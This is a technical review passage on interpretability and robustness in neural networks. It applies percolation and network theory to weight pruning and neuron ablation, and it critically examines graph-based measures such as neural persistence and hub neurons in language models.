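Researchers can also make a model's parts easier to separate by training it with most of its weights at zero, so that each neuron takes input from only a few others. Tracing one neuron back through two layers involves about a million connections if every neuron has 1,000 inputs, but only 110 if each has ten. Researchers can isolate small circuits in transformers trained this way.

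The main objection is that these circuits belong to models trained to have them. An ordinary model might solve the same task differently, with many more connections. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* were also much harder to validate by causal scrubbing than by mean ablation.

Parameter decomposition starts from a finished model and splits its weights into a sum:

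W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

The aim is to find simple components, with only a few needed for each input. A component can involve many neurons, and a neuron can belong to many components, so the method doesn't require functions to follow the boundaries between neurons. An experimenter can ablate a component by subtracting it from the weights.

The difficulty is that any table of weights can be split in endless ways. Take a layer with two inputs and the weights

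W = [3 1; 1 3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Two possible splits are

- by sum and difference: [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]
- by input: [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3]

A split is better when only one component contributes for each input and the other gives zero. This favours the first split if the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the second if they are always (1, 0) or (0, 1). The weights are the same in both cases, so the inputs determine which components look like functional parts.

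### Why a map may fail on other inputs

The same problem affects every kind of unit. An experimenter chooses a unit because of its behaviour on particular inputs, but it may behave differently on others, for at least three reasons.

A neuron can seem selective for a concept by chance, because a search through many thousands of neurons will find some that happen to respond well to a small set of sentences. Wu and colleagues measured selectivity with d′, the difference between a neuron's average activations on two kinds of text, divided by the spread of those activations. In one representative model, the neurons most selective for a concept had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them, but only about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, these neurons did worse on the new sentences than neurons chosen for meaningless pseudo-concepts.

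The first set of inputs may also fail to separate two properties. A neuron that responds most strongly to "17" may represent the quantity or just recognise the digits. Wu and colleagues took neurons whose activity peaked at a particular number and tested them with the numbers written as words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between a neuron's responses to digits and to words was typically 0.59–0.70, compared with 0.30–0.51 for random neurons. In the Qwen3 models it ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, so many of their apparent number neurons seem to depend on how the number is written.

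Finally, as with activation patching, comparing two prompts misses any neuron that responds to both in the same way. A map based on pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" could therefore omit a neuron that is necessary for addition, and that neuron might appear only when the experimenter compares addition with something else.

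## Random failure and targeted removal in network theory

A functional map of a neural network usually leaves out how its parts are connected. Network science studies connections in systems as different as the Internet, power grids and food webs, and it includes a mathematical theory of how many parts a system can lose before it breaks into disconnected pieces. Researchers who damage neural networks often borrow terms from this theory, such as hub, attack and phase transition, but its predictions apply to neural networks only if its assumptions hold for them.

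In network theory, a network is a set of nodes joined by links, and a node's degree is its number of links. The giant component is a group of nodes that are all connected by paths and make up a sizeable share of the network. If the nodes are computers, those in the giant component can all exchange messages, while the others can reach only a few neighbours.

### Random failures and attacks on hubs

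In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, for a mean degree of 4. In the first network, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had a degree fairly close to the mean. They grew the second network one node at a time, making each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a scale-free network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have many.

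They then removed nodes, either at random or in order of degree, starting with the highest. They called the second procedure an attack. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average distance between nodes unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. Most nodes in that network have few links, so random removal mostly hits nodes that lie on few paths between other nodes. Maps of the Internet and of part of the web behaved much like the scale-free network.

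The textbook *Network Science* estimates what share of nodes must be removed before each of ten real networks breaks up. An email network broke up after losing 92% of its nodes at random, but only 4% when the most connected nodes (hubs) were removed first. For a network of interacting proteins, the figures were 88% and 6%. The difference was much smaller for a network of scientific citations (96% and 76%), which has a very high mean degree. Hubs may therefore matter less in densely connected networks, and most layers of a neural network are extremely dense.

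### When the giant component disappears

Percolation theory predicts how much random removal a network can withstand. In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000) derived this limit for networks in which each node has a set number of links but the connections are otherwise random.

Suppose we follow a random link to the node at its end. The link is 100 times as likely to lead to a particular node with 100 links as to a particular node with one. The average degree of the node we arrive at is therefore higher than the mean degree of the network. It equals

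κ = (mean of k²) / (mean of k)

where k is a node's degree. One of this node's links is the one we arrived by, which leaves κ − 1 onward links on average. If a fraction f of all nodes is missing, each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − f. The giant component survives as long as we can continue to more than one node on average:

(κ − 1) · (1 − f) > 1

The critical fraction is therefore

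f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

The derivation ignores loops, which Cohen and colleagues show are negligible at the threshold if the network is large.

Two networks with a mean degree of 4 can have very different thresholds. In a large random network, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so their mean square is 4² + 4 = 20. This gives κ = 5 and a threshold of 75%. In an invented network with a few large hubs, 36% of the nodes have 2 links, 63% have 3, and the other 1% have 139. The mean degree is again 4, but the mean square is about 200, so κ is about 50 and the threshold is about 98%.

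*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, describes an extension of the theory to attacks. The review allows a node's chance of removal to depend on its degree, and the condition for survival becomes

Σ P(k) · k(k − 1) / (mean of k) > 1

where P(k) is the share of the original nodes that have k links and survive the attack. With every node present, the sum is κ − 1. In the invented network it starts at 49, and the hubs contribute almost 48 of this. Removing them leaves 1.1, so the network is already close to breaking up after losing 1% of its nodes.

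| | Poisson network | Hub-dominated network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 4 | 4 |
| Mean squared degree | 20 | 200 |
| κ | 5 | 50 |
| Threshold, random removal | 75% | 98% |
| Threshold, highest degree first | 36% | 9% |

These figures conflict with those of Albert and colleagues, who put the threshold of their random network at about 28% for both random removal and attack. The formula is probably right, because it matches simulations in *Network Science*, where a random network with a mean degree of 2 fell apart at about 50% removal. *Nature* also printed a correction to the original paper (*Erratum*, 2001). The difference between random failure and attack does not depend on the disputed figure.

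In scale-free networks with a wide enough spread of degrees, κ keeps growing with network size, so the threshold approaches 100%. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the Internet would survive the random loss of over 99% of its nodes. *Network Science* calculates a threshold of 97% from a measured κ of 37.91, but its table of real networks lists 92%. The formula is only approximate for real networks because they are not wired at random.

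### Does a trained network fail when it falls apart?

Applied to a trained neural network, the theory would support this argument:

1. The network stays connected under random removal up to the percolation threshold.
2. It works as long as it stays connected, and fails when it does not.
3. Therefore it fails at the percolation threshold.

The first premise needs some adjustment because a neural network has layers and its links run in one direction, but the reasoning is the same. If every unit in a dense layer has 1,000 onward links, randomly removing a fraction f leaves each unit with an average of 1,000 · (1 − f) links, which falls to 1 when f reaches 99.9%. *Evolution of networks* shows that the threshold is the same for links and nodes, so the experimenter can remove either weights or neurons.

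A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer. A path crosses a stack of fully connected layers if at least one unit survives in each layer. If every unit has a probability p of being missing, the chance of this for L layers of W units is

(1 − p^W)^L

In a network of 32 layers with 1,000 units each, the chance that a path through all the layers remains is 99.9% when 99% of the units are missing, and less than one in a million when 99.9% are missing.

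Devlin and Sanders (2025) point out in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* that a network with no path from input to output gives the same output for every input. A network therefore needs such a path to work, but having one is not enough. AlexNet lost most of its accuracy when Cheney and colleagues deleted half of the weights leading into its first layer, even though many paths remained. Connection is an incomplete measure of function even in communication networks. Cohen, Erez and colleagues note in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that attacks become disruptive before they reach the percolation threshold.

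One reason for the difference is that percolation theory treats all links as equal, whereas the weights in a neural network vary in size and sign. Suppose a unit receives +3 from one neuron and −3 from another, so its total input is 0. Deleting one link changes the total to 3 or −3, and deleting both returns it to 0. A second cut can therefore reduce the harm done by the first, as happened when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut a second connection in their game-playing network. This cannot happen in percolation, because removing a link never makes the giant component larger.

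Skip connections show even more clearly that a network can stay connected after it stops working. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every block, so if an experimenter deleted all of the blocks, the input would still have a path to the output, but the model would be unable to continue a sentence.

The distinction between random and hub-dominated networks is also hard to apply. Every unit in a dense layer has the same number of links, so a hub could only be a unit with unusually large weights or activations. Researchers have looked for such units in language models. The critical sets found in these models resemble hubs only in how much harm removing them does, since the search did not rank neurons by degree.

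### Sparse networks under random and targeted removal

Percolation should matter more in a network with few links. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, with only 1% of the possible links into each, and a dense final layer. After each round of training, they deleted the weakest links and added the same number of new ones, either at random or with a rule that predicts likely links from the existing ones.

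In *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the prediction rule and reported that MLPs with 1% of their links classified images better than fully connected ones.

Sulyok and colleagues removed links from the trained networks in three different orders, without retraining, and tested them on images of handwritten digits, clothing, Japanese characters and letters. When they removed links at random, accuracy declined steadily and reached its minimum when about 80% of the links were gone. When they removed the largest weights first, accuracy fell very steeply. It reached its minimum after they had removed 1–5% of the links according to the paper's results, or 3–10% according to its discussion. When they removed the smallest weights first, accuracy fell only slightly, even with 80% of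 the links gone.

A rough count of paths makes it unlikely that these networks fail because they become disconnected, although the minimum at 80% under random removal is close to the percolation threshold. That threshold should be near 90%, since each unit has about ten onward links. With ten links at each step, there are about 784 · 10³, or 784,000, paths from the 784 input pixels to the last hidden layer. If removal takes a fraction f of the links evenly from all three layers, (1 − f)³ of the paths remain.

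| Order of removal | Links removed | Paths remaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights first | 5% | 86% | At or near its minimum |
| Random | 80% | 0.8% | At or near its minimum |
| Smallest weights first | 80% | 0.8% | Slightly reduced |

The networks can fail when most of their paths are intact and still work when less than 1% remain. This path count assumes that large and small weights are scattered evenly, which may not be true after training, and Sulyok and colleagues did not measure the giant component. But the assumption would have to be badly wrong for connectivity to explain these results.

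The targeted removal also differs from an attack as Albert and colleagues define it, because it targets links by weight rather than nodes by degree. Its effect may not hold in other networks. Yu and colleagues removed the 7,000 largest weights in Llama-7B, apart from the super weight, with little harm, although that is only about one weight in a million.

Networks with randomly added links withstood the loss of small weights better in all four tests, while those with links added by the prediction rule withstood random removal slightly better in three. Sulyok and colleagues suggest that this is because random placement led to more weights of medium and fairly large size. Removing the smallest weights leaves these in place, but random removal deletes some of them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the weights alone. They are also inconsistent about random noise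 added to the weights, reporting results that favour the prediction rule but writing in their discussion that random placement does better.

### When a sudden drop is a phase transition

The almost vertical drop in accuracy looks like a phase transition, the term that *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* uses for the collapse of language models. In percolation theory, only an infinitely large network has a phase transition in the strict sense. In a finite network, the giant component disappears over a range of damage, and this range narrows as the network grows. To test for a phase transition, an experimenter would therefore have to damage networks of several sizes, trained on the same task, and show that the drop gets steeper with size and settles at a fixed fraction of missing parts. Sulyok and colleagues used only one size of hidden layer.

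A drop that gets steeper is not enough by itself. The table uses the layered-network formula for 32-layer stacks to show how many units an experimenter must remove at random for the chance of a path to fall from 90% to 10%, and how many units then remain.

| Units per layer | Removed at 90% | Removed at 10% | Units left per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 77% | 4.4 to 2.3 |
| 100 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 5.6 to 2.6 |
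| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 5.7 to 2.7 |

In every case, the drop happens as the number of surviving units per layer falls by about half. It narrows from 21 percentage points of damage to 0.3 as the layers become wider, because damage is measured as a fraction of a larger layer. The threshold also keeps moving towards 100%. Devlin and Sanders prove that a threshold strictly between 0 and 100% appears only if layer width grows in proportion to the logarithm of the depth. A path almost always survives if the layers are much wider than this, and almost never if they are much narrower.

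The choice of measure can also create a sudden drop. Suppose the correct answer's score leads by 2 points on every question, and each 1% of weights removed reduces the lead by 0.1. Accuracy stays at 100% until a fifth of the weights are gone and then falls to zero, even though the lead shrinks steadily. The experimenter needs a measure that can change gradually, such as the lead. They also have to fix the order of removal in advance, because a search that stops at the first large failure, like the one for critical sets, makes any decline look more abrupt.

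Percolation theory also predicts what happens close to the threshold. According to *Network Science*, the average size of the small components rises sharply there, and the size of the giant component shrinks as a power of the distance to the threshold:

size of giant component ∝ (f_c − f)^β

For random networks, β is 1 whatever their mean degree. In trained networks, copies with equal amounts of random damage might differ most in performance near the threshold, corresponding to the first effect. If the exponent also stayed the same across networks of different sizes and designs, that would be strong evidence of a phase transition.

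Without such evidence, it is safer to describe the whole curve. One way, given in *Network resilience* (2020), is to add up the size of the giant component over an entire attack. Morcos and colleagues computed a similar measure for trained networks, the area under the curve of accuracy against deleted units.

### Failures that spread

In percolation theory, removing a node affects other nodes only by cutting paths. The review points out that real failures often spread, for example when the loss of a busy router sends more traffic to others than they can handle. It describes a model of such cascades by Watts, in which a node switches on when a certain fraction of its neighbours are on. If "on" means failed and the threshold is 20%, one failed neighbour brings down a node with up to five links, while a node with 1,000 links fails only after 200 of its neighbours have.

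Applied directly to a dense layer, Watts's model would predict that the loss of one weight never spreads. This prediction can be wrong, since Llama-7B collapses without its super weight. A version for trained networks would at least have to account for the size of each input, because one very large activation can outweigh thousands of others. It would also have to allow later parts to offset a failure, as they do in self-repair, whereas in Watts's model a failure can only spread or stop.

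Resilience models track node activity over time and predict when weakening links will tip the whole system into a different state. A well-known example is *Universal resilience patterns in complex networks*. In *Author Correction*, Gao, Barzel and Barabási (2019) replaced three panels of one of its figures and reported that the results still fitted the theory. Like attractors, these models are hard to apply to a single pass through a transformer, because activity has no time to settle. They might fit better when a language model writes a long text, since each new word becomes part of its input. The loops of repeated sentences in damaged models would be a good place to look for a tipping point.

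There seem to be no published tests of cascade or resilience models on trained neural networks. For percolation, Sulyok and colleagues cite an experiment on living neural networks that found a percolation transition when the experimenters chemically blocked the receptors through which neurons receive signals.

For artificial networks, Devlin and Sanders come closest to a testable prediction, though it concerns training rather than later damage. If dropout leaves no path from input to output at some training step, that step can teach the network nothing about how the input relates to the answer. Devlin and Sanders prove that this limits how far the weights can move in networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its result. When dropout switches off individual weights, each with probability p, the limit for n layers of W units is proportional to

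exp( −n · p^(W²) )

With 100 layers and half of the weights switched off, this factor is about 0.002 with two units per layer and almost 1 with ten. The effect therefore disappears in layers far narrower than those of any modern language model. Devlin and Sanders leave open whether the effect slows training in practice.

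## Graphs built from a network's weights and activity

To apply network theory to a trained neural network, researchers first turn it into one of two kinds of graph. In a weight graph, the nodes are neurons and the links are weights. In an activity graph, a link shows how closely the activations of two neurons rise and fall together as the network processes an input. Unlike the weight graph, the activity graph can change with each input.

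Neither is a graph of causes. A large weight has no effect if the neuron that feeds it always outputs zero, and two large weights of opposite sign can cancel out. An activity graph can link neurons that do not affect each other at all. Suppose neuron A drives neurons B and C, and each of them adds its own independent noise:

B = A + noise
C = A + other noise

If A has a variance of 1 and each noise term has a variance of 0.25, the correlation between B and C is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The activity graph therefore has a strong link between them, but setting B to zero does not change C.

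An activity graph can also miss a real dependency. Suppose neuron B copies neuron A exactly, and neuron D computes A − B plus noise. A and B cancel out, so D correlates with neither. Setting B to zero still changes D, which becomes A plus noise.

Weight graphs also have a practical problem, because all the neurons in a fully connected layer have the same degree. In *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018) ignored weights below a threshold to avoid this. Their network had about 1.6 million connections and had learned the structure of handwritten digits without labels. They grouped neurons that respond to similar image patterns and compared each group's average degree with its average strength (the sum of a neuron's weights). The correlation was 0.56 in the first layer and −0.71 in the second. The main results held for several thresholds, but they concede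 that these properties hardly explain how the network works.

### Null models

A graph property may have nothing to do with what a network has learned. To check, researchers compare the network with a null model, a randomised version that keeps some chosen properties and destroys the rest. Filan, for example, shuffled the weights to test for clusters.

Activity graphs also need null models, because some high correlations arise by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) looks for neurons that behave alike in separately trained copies of GPT-2 small. As a baseline, it randomly rotates one copy's layer, which mixes the neurons together but keeps the layer's overall information. It counts a neuron as universal only if its correlation with a neuron in the other copy exceeds its correlation with the rotated layer by more than 0.5.

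A null model can also serve as a perturbation. The experimenter shuffles a trained network's weights and measures its accuracy. If the network still works, it did not depend on the properties that the shuffle destroyed.

### Five disturbances on easy and hard tasks

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) used this as one of five tests in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They trained MLPs, each with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, to distinguish two classes of image. They chose an easy and a hard task by measuring how similar the classes look. Among handwritten digits, 0 and 7 were the least alike, and 7 and 9 the most alike.

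For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the paper lists classes 0 and 7 as both the easiest and the hardest pair, so at least one listing must be a misprint. Class 0 is T-shirts and class 7 is sneakers, so they are plausibly the easy pair. The hard pair is unknown, though *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) suggests pullovers and shirts are hard to tell apart.

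The intact networks classified over 98% of images correctly for every pair of digits, so accuracy alone hardly distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. Disturbing the networks made the difference in difficulty visible without any retraining.

In the first test, Jankowski and colleagues pruned the networks, deleting more and more of the smallest weights. The hard-task networks lost accuracy much sooner than the easy-task ones. In the second, they replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1. The easy-task networks remained fairly accurate, but the hard-task networks fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

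The researchers also combined the two tests, pruning the hard-task networks and then reducing the remaining weights to their signs. Surprisingly, accuracy rose suddenly once they had pruned enough. At some levels of pruning, the sign-only network was even more accurate than the equally pruned network with its original weights.

This could happen, for example, in a hypothetical neuron with one weight of 2 and thirty weights of −0.05, if all its inputs are 1.

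| Weights | Total input |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Signs only | 1 − 30 = −29 |
| Signs only, small weights pruned | 1 |
| Signs only, half of the small weights flipped | 1 − 15 + 15 = 1 |

Reducing the weights to signs makes the thirty weak links as strong as the important one. Pruning the weak links first restores the correct sign of the total. Consistent with this, pruning the largest weights or random ones did not improve the sign-only networks.

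Jankowski and colleagues compare the sudden rise to a phase transition. It differs from the breakdown that percolation theory describes, because the network improves as it loses links. They found similar curves with hidden layers of 32 and 128 neurons, but they do not report that the rise became steeper with size, as it should in a phase transition.

The third test added random noise to the weights. This generally harmed the original networks, especially the hard-task ones. But accuracy improved when the researchers added a moderate amount of noise before reducing each weight to its sign. They liken this to stochastic resonance, an effect in physics where noise makes a weak signal easier to detect.

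The improvement makes sense if we work out what the noise does to the signs. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between −a and a. For a weight w no larger than a, the average sign after adding noise is

average of sign(w + noise) = w / a

For example, under noise of up to 0.1, a weight of 0.02 stays positive 60% of the time, so its average sign is 0.2, while a weight of 0.1 always stays positive. Noise therefore gives small weights a smaller influence again, at least on average over many weights. The noise also adds random error, which dominates when the noise is too strong.

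The fourth test flipped the signs of the smallest weights, and flipping some of them also improved the sign-only networks (last row of the table). Jankowski and colleagues rightly warn that this does not make the small weights the most important ones. They conclude that the arrangement of positive and negative weights matters more than the exact sizes. This fits the results on the easy tasks, but on the hard tasks the networks failed even with every sign intact. The gains from pruning and noise suggest that those networks also depend on the difference between large and small weights.

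### Seven ways to shuffle the weights

The fifth test shuffled the weights in seven ways. A neuron's positive degree is its number of positive links, and its negative degree is its number of negative links. The table shows what each shuffle preserves between a layer of input neurons and a layer of output neurons, and whether the networks trained on the easy task still worked.

| | What moves | Signs stay in place | Degrees kept | Accuracy |
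|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All weights, anywhere in the layer | No | No | Chance |
| B | Positive weights among positive links, negative among negative | Yes | All | High |
| C | Each input neuron's weights, among its own links | No | Input side | Chance |
| D | Each output neuron's weights, among its own links | No | Output side | Chance |
| E | As B, but only within each input neuron | Yes | All | High |
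| F | As B, but only within each output neuron | Yes | All | High |
| G | Pairs of positive links swap endpoints | No | All | Chance |

Shuffle G might replace the positive links from neuron 1 to neuron 3 and from neuron 2 to neuron 4 with positive links from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3. Each neuron keeps the same number of positive links, but they connect it to different neurons.

Jankowski and colleagues say that high accuracy requires a shuffle to preserve the distributions of positive and negative degrees and to keep the sign of every link. The first condition is redundant, because a neuron's numbers of positive and negative links cannot change if every link keeps its sign. Shuffle G shows that preserving the degrees is not enough on its own, so the results give no evidence that degree itself matters. The networks needed the complete pattern of signs, which for 784 pixels and 64 hidden neurons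 means 50,176 signs in the first layer alone.

Even this pattern was not enough for the hard task. Under shuffle B, accuracy on 7 and 9 fell by nearly 50 percentage points, about the most it could. When the researchers combined shuffling with heavy pruning, the easy-task networks recovered gradually and the hard-task networks abruptly, much like the sign-only networks.

The researchers propose measuring a task's complexity by how much accuracy the network loses in such tests. Across pairs of digits, the losses from shuffle B and from reduction to signs had a rank correlation of 0.96. This is weaker support than it seems, because both tests keep the signs of the weights and destroy the information about which weights are large. The spread of the weights, a simpler statistic, did not work as a measure of difficulty, because it was smaller for the easy task than for the hard one among digits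 but larger among clothes. The researchers did not try the margin by which the intact network scores the correct class above the others, which might also show that a task contains many close decisions.

### Layers of a small language model

Jankowski and colleagues then applied the tests to DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters. They used a version trained to find and classify names in text, and disturbed six layers one at a time: the layer that encodes each token's position, two layers in the first transformer block, two in the last block, and the output layer.

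The early layers were the most fragile. When the researchers kept only the signs of one early layer's weights and pruned it, the model's answers soon became almost random. The deepest layers worked well with only the signs of their weights. Shuffle B had almost no effect on later layers and damaged early layers less than keeping only the signs did. The model still performed reasonably well after shuffle A, which had reduced the image classifiers to guessing. The researchers attribute this to the skip connections.

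Reducing weights to their signs may do more harm than shuffling them because, unlike shuffling, it changes the sizes of the weights as a group. If a typical weight in a layer is 0.05, replacing every weight with 1 or −1 makes the layer's output about 20 times as large. This may matter little in an image classifier with one hidden layer, but in a transformer the enlarged output can make the skip connection's contribution negligible.

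Flipping some of the position layer's weights was more harmful than flipping all of them, and this result remains unexplained. Jankowski and colleagues suggest that each of the model's six blocks reverses the sign again, so that an even number of blocks restores it. This is doubtful because a skip connection passes on its input without reversing it.

### Reducing a weight graph to one number

Other researchers have tried to summarise the whole weight graph in one number. The clustering coefficient, a standard measure in network science, is how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) tested whether it could be used to distinguish well-trained networks from badly trained ones. They trained digit classifiers without hidden layers to an accuracy of about 91%, and deliberately spoiled the training of others, which reached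 only 38–65%. The clustering coefficient did not separate the two groups.

It would be surprising if it had, because links in such a network run only between inputs and outputs, so two neighbours of the same node are never linked. The ordinary clustering coefficient is therefore zero whatever the weights are. The paper does not specify whether it used a version adapted to such graphs. It also gives two learning rates for the spoiled training, 0.00001 in the text and about 0.32 in a caption. The smaller one is more plausible because, according to the text, training could not converge.

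Rieck and colleagues proposed a different number, neural persistence. They divide the size of every weight by the largest in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Then they start with unconnected neurons and add the links from strongest to weakest. Whenever a link joins two separate groups of neurons, they record its value w. The persistence of a layer is

NP = √( Σ (1 − w)² )

summed over the recorded links. For example, take inputs a and b, outputs c and d, and links ac = 1, bd = 0.6, ad = 0.4 and bc = 0.1. The first three links each join two groups. The fourth connects neurons that are already in one group, so it does not count. The persistence is √(0² + 0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.72. To compare layers of different sizes, the researchers divide this by its largest possible value.

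Neural persistence separated the well-trained networks from the spoiled ones. It was also higher in networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation. The researchers used it to decide when to stop training, so they didn't have to set aside test images. On Fashion-MNIST, their rule stopped training half a pass through the data earlier on average than the usual rule, and accuracy was 0.08% lower.

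They also tried a simple sum based on the sizes of all the weights, but a stopping rule based on it never ended training. They took this as a sign that persistence captures something the sum misses. The comparison may have been unfair, since weights can keep growing during training, while persistence measures them relative to the largest one.

*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) made a more thorough comparison and found that persistence mainly reflects the variance of the weights and how spatially concentrated the large weights are. In deep networks, it provided little information beyond the variance, which takes much less computation. The paper also proposes an extended measure, deep graph persistence, and uses it to detect when a network's inputs differ from its training data, which is a different task from predicting the effects of internal damage.

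### A measure of activity over time

Summary numbers for activity face a similar problem. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, adapted one from brain research to GPT-2 medium. They recorded 128 activations while the model wrote 256 tokens, and computed

Ψ′ = 0.5 · H + 0.5 · M

H is high when slow fluctuations in the activations resemble those of a waking human brain. M is high when the activations move in and out of step with one another. Both are standardised, so an average trial scores zero on each.

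The researchers compared prompts that call for reasoning with prompts that ask for repetition, and with very random sampling of the next token. They also damaged the model's last four blocks, either by removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each block or by adding noise to the weights. Each condition had 15 trials.

| Condition | All recorded blocks | Blocks 1 and 4 | Blocks 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
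| Intact, reasoning | 0.411 | 0.196 | 0.417 |
| Intact, repetition | −0.575 | −0.787 | −0.503 |
| Intact, random sampling | −0.194 | −0.048 | −0.247 |
| Heads removed, reasoning | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.115 |
| Weight noise, reasoning | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.219 |

Across all recorded blocks, the intact model scored higher than both damaged models, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.113 and 0.125). In the early blocks, the model without most of its late heads scored more than twice as high as the intact model. The paper nevertheless claims that the intact model on reasoning prompts ranked highest in both subsets of blocks.

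A more basic problem is that the researchers damaged blocks 20 to 23 but recorded only blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Damage to a late block can affect an earlier one only by changing the generated text, which the model then reads as input. If both models had read the same text, the recordings would have been identical, and so would Ψ′. The measure therefore detects a difference in the text rather than the damage. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the damage reaches the recorded blocks only indirectly, and they suggest recording the damaged blocks. They also note that they did not control for how varied or predictable the text was, so a count of distinct words might separate the conditions equally well.

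The published statistics are also inconsistent. With 15 trials per condition, the reported means and standard errors imply an F statistic of about 23 for the overall difference between conditions, but the paper gives 3.75. An F statistic compares variation between conditions with variation within them, so the mismatch may mean that the reported standard errors are too small.

### Hub neurons in language models

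The best case for a graph measure comes from activity graphs of language models. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each of about 10,000 texts. The nodes are the coordinates of the residual stream after one layer, and each link is the correlation between two coordinates across the text's tokens. Since all the nodes belong to the same layer, none sends a signal to another at that layer, so every link must come from shared inputs or other common influences.

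The researchers first used the graphs to predict the model's perplexity on each text. In GPT-2, a linear formula based on the graph explained 85% of the variance in perplexity, compared with 40% for one based on activations. With only 1% of the links kept, the graph-based formula still explained over 60%. The comparison favours the graph because 768 neurons have almost 300,000 distinct correlations, which give the graph-based formula many more inputs.

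They then looked for hubs in two small Qwen2.5 models by picking the 50 neurons with the highest degree in the average graph. Almost 40 of these were also hubs in the graph of every text.

To test whether hubs matter, the researchers set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models and measured accuracy on MMLU. In the smallest model, 1% is only about nine neurons. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while removing those with the highest activation or the highest degree lowered it by at least 20%. The losses from removing the hubs were:

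| Model size (parameters) | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 57.5% |
| 3 billion | 61.6% |
| 7 billion | 66.6% |
| 14 billion | 69.8% |

These drops are probably relative to the original accuracy rather than in percentage points. In a separate pruning test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored over 51% after a drop of 11.73%. If that drop is relative, the intact model scored about 58%, and losing 57.5% of that score when the hubs were removed would leave about 25%, the score for guessing. If both drops were in percentage points, removing the hubs would have left only about 5%. All five models may therefore have fallen to guessing, with the larger ones losing more because they started higher.

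The paper's figure of 95.5% for the largest model compares removing neurons by degree with removing them by activation. It most likely means that removal by degree caused an accuracy loss 95.5% larger than removal by activation. The loss from removing the most active neurons would then be about 36%.

### Does degree add anything to activation size?

In all five models, removing the neurons with the highest degree did more harm than removing those with the highest activation. Zheng and colleagues found the same in LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, and *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it for two image question-answering tests. Ranking neurons by degree therefore seems to identify important ones that ranking by activation size misses. This does not show that the graph's links matter, because high-degree neurons may differ from others in some simpler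 way.

The Qwen2.5 hubs may come from the massive activation that many language models have on the first token. The correlations include this token, and a single extreme value can create a correlation. If two neurons are unrelated on every other token, but both jump to 20 times their usual spread on the first of 256, their correlation is about 0.61. Massive activations keep the same positions whatever the prompt, so these neurons would be hubs in every text. They could also have unremarkable average activations, and removing them would probably be disastrous. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but recomputing the graphs without the first token would be easy.

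The same effect might help explain the perplexity predictions. The same jump gives a correlation of only 0.28 in a text of 1,024 tokens, so the graph can indicate how long a text is. The texts ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and models usually predict longer texts better because they have more context. A fair comparison would include text length among the simpler predictors.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest practical uses for the graphs. Setting the 10% of neurons with the lowest degree to zero in one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy by 2.86%. With 25% of neurons set to zero, the model did much better than one pruned with Wanda, which scored about 30%. But Wanda was designed to delete individual weights rather than whole neurons, and the comparison does not include random removal of the same number of neurons.

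A second use is detecting false answers, where the graphs improved accuracy by up to 9.73% over methods based on activations. The researchers also report that, for over 80% of questions, graphs were more similar within the groups of true and false answers than between them. However, their formula appears to include each graph's correlation with itself, which is always 1. With only about seven answers per question, this could produce a positive result even if the graphs for true and false answers did not differ systematically.

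A stricter test of hubs would compare them with neurons that match them in everything except degree. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) does part of this in a simulation of biological neurons. It compares removing the best-connected 7.5% of excitatory neurons with two controls, removing equally many random neurons and removing equally many random connections. Removing the hubs made the network's response weaker and later than either control did, so the number of neurons or connections removed cannot explain the effect. For language models, the controls would need to match the hubs in average activation, spread of activation and value on the first token.

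Groups of neurons need a similar check. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests a group of nine neurons involved in adding the plural "-s" by keeping every subset of them and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction. This requires testing 512 combinations, but unlike a count of links, it shows directly which neurons the behaviour needs and which can replace each other.

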